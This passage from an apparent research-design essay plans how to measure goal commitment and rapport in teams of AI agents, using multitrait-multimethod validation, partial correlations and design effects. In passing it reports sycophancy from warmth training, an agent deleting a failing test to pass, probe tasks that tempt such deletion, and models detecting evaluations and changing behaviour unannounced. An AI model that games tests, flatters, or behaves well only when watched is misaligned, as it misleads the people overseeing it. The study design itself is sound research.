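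### Changing warmth and little else

A prompt that asks for warmth may change more than tone. *Training language models to be warm and empathetic makes them less reliable* (2025) found that warmth training also made models more sycophantic. *Empathy Is Not the Scapegoat for Declines in Factuality and Reliability* (2026) disputes that empathy is to blame, and proposes prompts that put accuracy first or warn against sycophancy. The warm invoicing teams should get a similar prompt that asks them to use friendly wording but check each other's work as strictly as they otherwise would.

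A shared history can also affect cooperation. Liu, Li and colleagues (2026), in *The Memory Curse*, had agents play four games for up to 500 rounds and varied how many past rounds they could see. A longer history reduced cooperation in 18 of 28 combinations of model and game. Cooperation largely recovered when the researchers replaced the real history with an invented, cooperative one and kept the prompt the same length. The terse teams in the invoicing experiment should therefore also get a record of past jobs, but with other partners. It should be as long as the shared history and include as many kept promises. Since the design changes tone and shared history together, it can't show which affects rapport more. A follow-up could vary them separately.

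Warm agents may also tell each other more. The simplest precaution is to record how much each team writes, although writing more doesn't necessarily help. In *Scaling Inference-Time Compute with Teams of Coding Agents* (2026), stronger models wrote more to each other without scoring higher, and teams running on the weakest model lost 4.4 to 7.1 points when they could send messages.

A stricter precaution is to keep the information in the messages constant. Chu and Shen (2026), in *What Must LLM Agents Communicate?*, had agents choose facts by number, and a program then copied the exact values into the message. In the invoicing team, a program could attach the same facts about rounding and exchange rates to every message, so the agents would control only the words around them.

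Fixing the information agents share would hide any benefit from friendly agents sharing more of it. The researchers should therefore run the experiment both with free messages, to measure the total effect of warmth, and with fixed facts, to measure the effect of tone alone.

Even then, experimenters should check whether agents use the information they receive. When Chu and Shen gave a model a complete table of 1,024 entries, it answered only 22 of 25 questions about the table correctly. It answered all 25 correctly when they gave it more room to reason.

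### Scoring commitment away from the invoices

As with task cohesion in people, commitment scores shouldn't depend on the team's success, which can be misleading. In Malenfant's study, an automatic method for improving prompts raised the success rate of teams running on the model Muse Spark 1.1 from 22.2% to 100%, while the share of decisions in which agents made a sacrifice to help fell from 51.1% to 0.3%. The prompts relied on a pattern in the game, where the unsafe option always had the highest visible value. Success fell to 12.5% when Malenfant removed the pattern and to zero when he reversed it.

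The researchers should instead measure commitment with short *probe tasks* set in a different program, such as a timetable program for a ferry company. One probe might give an agent a failing test that it could delete, and another might leave a partner stuck on a subtask. Every team should face the same probes, whether or not one of its agents has a private goal.

Unlike people, AI agents can be copied, so researchers can save a team's conversation histories before the main job, give the probes to a copy, and let the original do the job without seeing them. Zheng, Luo and Luu (2026), in *Social Interaction Breaks Replicate Independence in Controlled-Clone LLM Agents*, similarly questioned agents every five rounds without adding the questions to the agents' histories.

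To account for skill, the experiment would also have each agent do its part of the job alone, because a team's result is a poor guide to its members' skill. In *Multi-Agent Teams Hold Experts Back* (2026), teams fell 6.3% to 41.1% short of their best member, even when they knew who the expert was.

### Two qualities and three methods

The other part of the design checks whether the scores measure two separate things. Psychologists do this with a test from Campbell and Fiske's *Convergent and Discriminant Validation by the Multitrait-Multimethod Matrix* (1959). Campbell and Fiske pointed out that any score reflects both the quality it is meant to measure and the method used. In a study of schoolchildren that they reprint, classmates' ratings of courtesy correlated at .74 with their ratings of honesty, but at only .13 with a word-association test of courtesy. The classmates probably based both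 ratings on their general impression of each child, which psychologists call a *halo effect*.

The solution is to measure each quality by several methods that are as different as possible. For commitment and rapport, they could be:

| | Behaviour | Transcript coding | Self-report |
|---|---|---|---|
| Goal commitment | Keeps a promise despite a temptation | Coders rate whether the work serves the shared goal | Agent predicts whether it would delete a failing test |
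| Rapport | Gives up credit to help this partner but not an equally able stranger | Coders count thanks and compliments | Agent predicts whether it would go easier on this partner than on a stranger |

Six measures have 15 correlations between them. Six of these compare the same quality across two methods, three compare the two qualities within one method, and six compare different qualities across different methods. With invented averages, the possible patterns look like this:

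| What the correlation compares | Two qualities | One quality | Mostly method |
|---|---|---|---|
| Same quality, different methods | .55 | .55 | .10 |
| Different qualities, same method | .25 | .60 | .60 |
| Different qualities, different methods | .15 | .50 | .10 |

If commitment and rapport are separate qualities, an agent that keeps its promises should also look committed in the transcript, but it won't necessarily look friendly. If they are the same quality, committed agents will look friendly whichever method is used to measure them. In the last column, the scores depend mostly on who or what produced them, as with the classmates' ratings.

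Campbell and Fiske also wanted the correlations among the qualities to follow the same pattern whichever method is used. With only two qualities, each method gives just one correlation, so there is no pattern to compare. Adding coordination as a third quality would give three correlations per method, and would also show whether the commitment scores are measuring coordination instead.

Researchers have to measure these correlations in the ordinary teams, because in the experiment they assign private goals and warmth independently. This pushes the correlation between commitment and rapport towards zero even if the two normally go together.

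### When measures of AI systems disagree

Tests of AI models often have trouble with *construct validity*, which is whether a test measures what it claims to. *Measuring what Matters* (2025) reviews 445 articles on language-model benchmarks and offers designers a checklist for better practice.

*What AI Benchmarks Actually Measure* (Desai, Truong and colleagues, 2026) adapted Campbell and Fiske's test to 56 benchmarks and 53 models. Reasoning benchmarks correlated about as well with knowledge benchmarks as with each other. One benchmark that was supposed to measure social bias ranked models more like the reasoning benchmarks than like other bias benchmarks. Whether two benchmarks both used a judge model was also a better predictor of how similarly they ranked models than whether they were supposed to measure the same thing.

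If one judge model scored both commitment and rapport, their scores could correlate because of the judge. Commitment and rapport should therefore be scored by different coders, some of them people. Contreras (2026), in *An LLM-Native Psychometric Instrument Reveals a Self-Report–Behavior Gap Across 25 Models*, compared models' descriptions of themselves with ratings of what they wrote. On average, the descriptions correlated at only .09 with people's ratings. For responsiveness, one of the five qualities studied, they correlated at .53 with judge models' ratings and .18 with people's. With only 25 models, the difference between .53 and .18 could partly be chance, but it suggests that self-report and a judge model may agree because both are language models, not because both are right.

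Low correlations between different qualities aren't enough to show that the measures work. In *Beyond Fixed Psychological Personas* (2026), two automatic methods of scoring psychological traits from text produced low correlations between different traits, but their scores for the same trait also correlated at only .06 on average. Campbell and Fiske list the possible explanations for such a result: neither method measures the trait, only one does, or the trait isn't a single thing. For example, if agents that keep promises to their partners also readily delete failing tests, goal commitment may need to be split into more than one quality.

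### From scores to performance

Once the measures work, the researchers can ask whether commitment and rapport predict how well teams do. A regression would estimate the contribution of each:

performance = a + b₁ × commitment + b₂ × rapport + b₃ × (commitment × rapport) + b₄ × solo skill + error

Each score is in standard deviations from the average. The product of commitment and rapport allows the effect of one to depend on the other. If b₂ is .10 and b₃ is .20, an extra standard deviation of rapport would raise performance by .30 for a team one standard deviation above average in commitment, but lower it by .10 for a team one standard deviation below. The second result would fit the friendly invoicing team whose reviewer congratulated the coder for deleting a test.

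The researchers should decide in advance how to measure performance, because the result can depend on the measure. In Kumar and colleagues' study, greater effort in the weak-link game was associated with reports that were more accurate but less complete and lower in quality.

A simpler calculation shows what it means to separate two related predictors. With invented numbers, suppose commitment correlates at .45 with performance, rapport at .30 with performance, and the two at .60 with each other. A *partial correlation* estimates how strongly commitment and performance would correlate among teams with equal rapport:

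(.45 − .30 × .60) / √((1 − .30²) × (1 − .60²)) = .27 / .76 ≈ .35

For rapport, among teams with equal commitment, it is:

(.30 − .45 × .60) / √((1 − .45²) × (1 − .60²)) = .03 / .71 ≈ .04

Commitment would therefore still predict performance among equally friendly teams. Rapport would also seem to predict performance if it were considered alone, since out of 200 teams, about 60 of the friendliest 100 would be in the top half for performance. But if all the teams were equally committed, only about 51 of the friendliest 100 would be in the top half, compared with 50 by chance. Friendly teams would do well almost entirely because they also tended to be committed.

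That wouldn't prove rapport useless, because it might have made the teams committed. The partial correlation would then leave out a real benefit of rapport. The experiment shows whether increasing rapport also increases commitment.

Noisy measures can cause the opposite mistake. Westfall and Yarkoni (2016), in *Statistically Controlling for Confounding Constructs Is Harder than You Think*, showed that researchers who control for a badly measured variable often find effects that don't exist. Suppose rapport's true correlation with performance is .27, all of it due to commitment. If half the variation in the commitment scores is noise, rapport's partial correlation would be about .16 instead of zero. With 200 independent teams, that would be statistically significant.

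Repeating each probe reduces the noise. Kumar and colleagues needed about 20 simulations of each game for a reliable estimate, and their statistical model also accounted for the remaining noise.

### Why 200 runs may not be 200 teams

Repeated runs of one model aren't independent in the way teams of different people are. Twenty runs can show quite precisely how that model behaves, but they reveal little about models in general. *A validity-guided workflow for robust large language model research in psychology* (2025) uses the term "pseudoreplication" for analysing a model's repeated responses as if they came from separate participants.

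*GYROval* (2026) gives a standard formula for the number by which to divide the sample size:

design effect = 1 + ρ × (runs per model − 1)

Here ρ is how similar one model's runs are, from 0 (no more similar than runs of different models) to 1 (identical). If ρ is .4, 20 runs of each of 10 models have a design effect of 8.6, so the 200 runs give about as much information as 23 independent runs. Four runs of each of 50 models would give about as much as 91. The ordinary teams should therefore cover as many models as possible. *GYROval* recommends about 50 models and reports that with 11 to 20, tests meant to give false alarms 5% of the time give them 8% to 12% of the time.

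The experiment needs fewer models because it compares teams that run on the same model and do the same job. Ten models doing 20 jobs in each of the four kinds of team would take 800 runs, but any conclusion about agents in general would still be based on only ten models.

The four agents in a team also don't count as four results. Zheng and colleagues gave copies of one model a personality questionnaire before and after 30 rounds of conversation on topics unrelated to personality. Their answers changed by about 0.18 points per trait more than those of copies that hadn't talked. Much of the change also appeared in agents that spent the time writing alone, so conversation wasn't the only cause. But teammates read and respond to each other's messages, so the researchers should still count each team as one result.

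### Success and suspicion

The researchers should score rapport before the main job, because success may make agents friendlier, as it seems to do with people. They could also measure this effect by copying a team halfway through the job, then telling one copy that every test had passed and the other that three had failed. Any consistent difference in rapport afterwards would be due to what the copies were told.

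Coders shouldn't know the result either. In one example from *Grounded but Not Immune* (2026), a judge model checked a database and confirmed that all 200 rows had moved correctly, but still marked the run as a failure because a false note from a supposed expert said something was wrong. A judge told that a team succeeded might similarly rate the team's messages as friendlier.

Finally, agents may recognise the experiment as a test. *A Model Organism for Studying Unverbalized Evaluation Awareness* (2026) describes evidence that models can tell tests from real use well above chance, and that this can change their behaviour, sometimes without them mentioning it in their reasoning. The size and direction of the change vary between models. A private offer of credit may look particularly like a trap, so agents that receive one might behave better than they would in real use.

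Raters can look for signs that agents suspect a test by using the scale in *Value Leakage* (2026), which runs from hedged remarks to confident statements that the model is being tested. Under this scale, the word "test" isn't always a sign of suspicion, which matters when the agents often write software tests. If agents with a private goal voice suspicion more often than the others, the experiment has probably underestimated how much the private goal weakens commitment. Researchers can't rule out suspicion even if no agent voices it, so they should make the probes look as much like ordinary work as possible.
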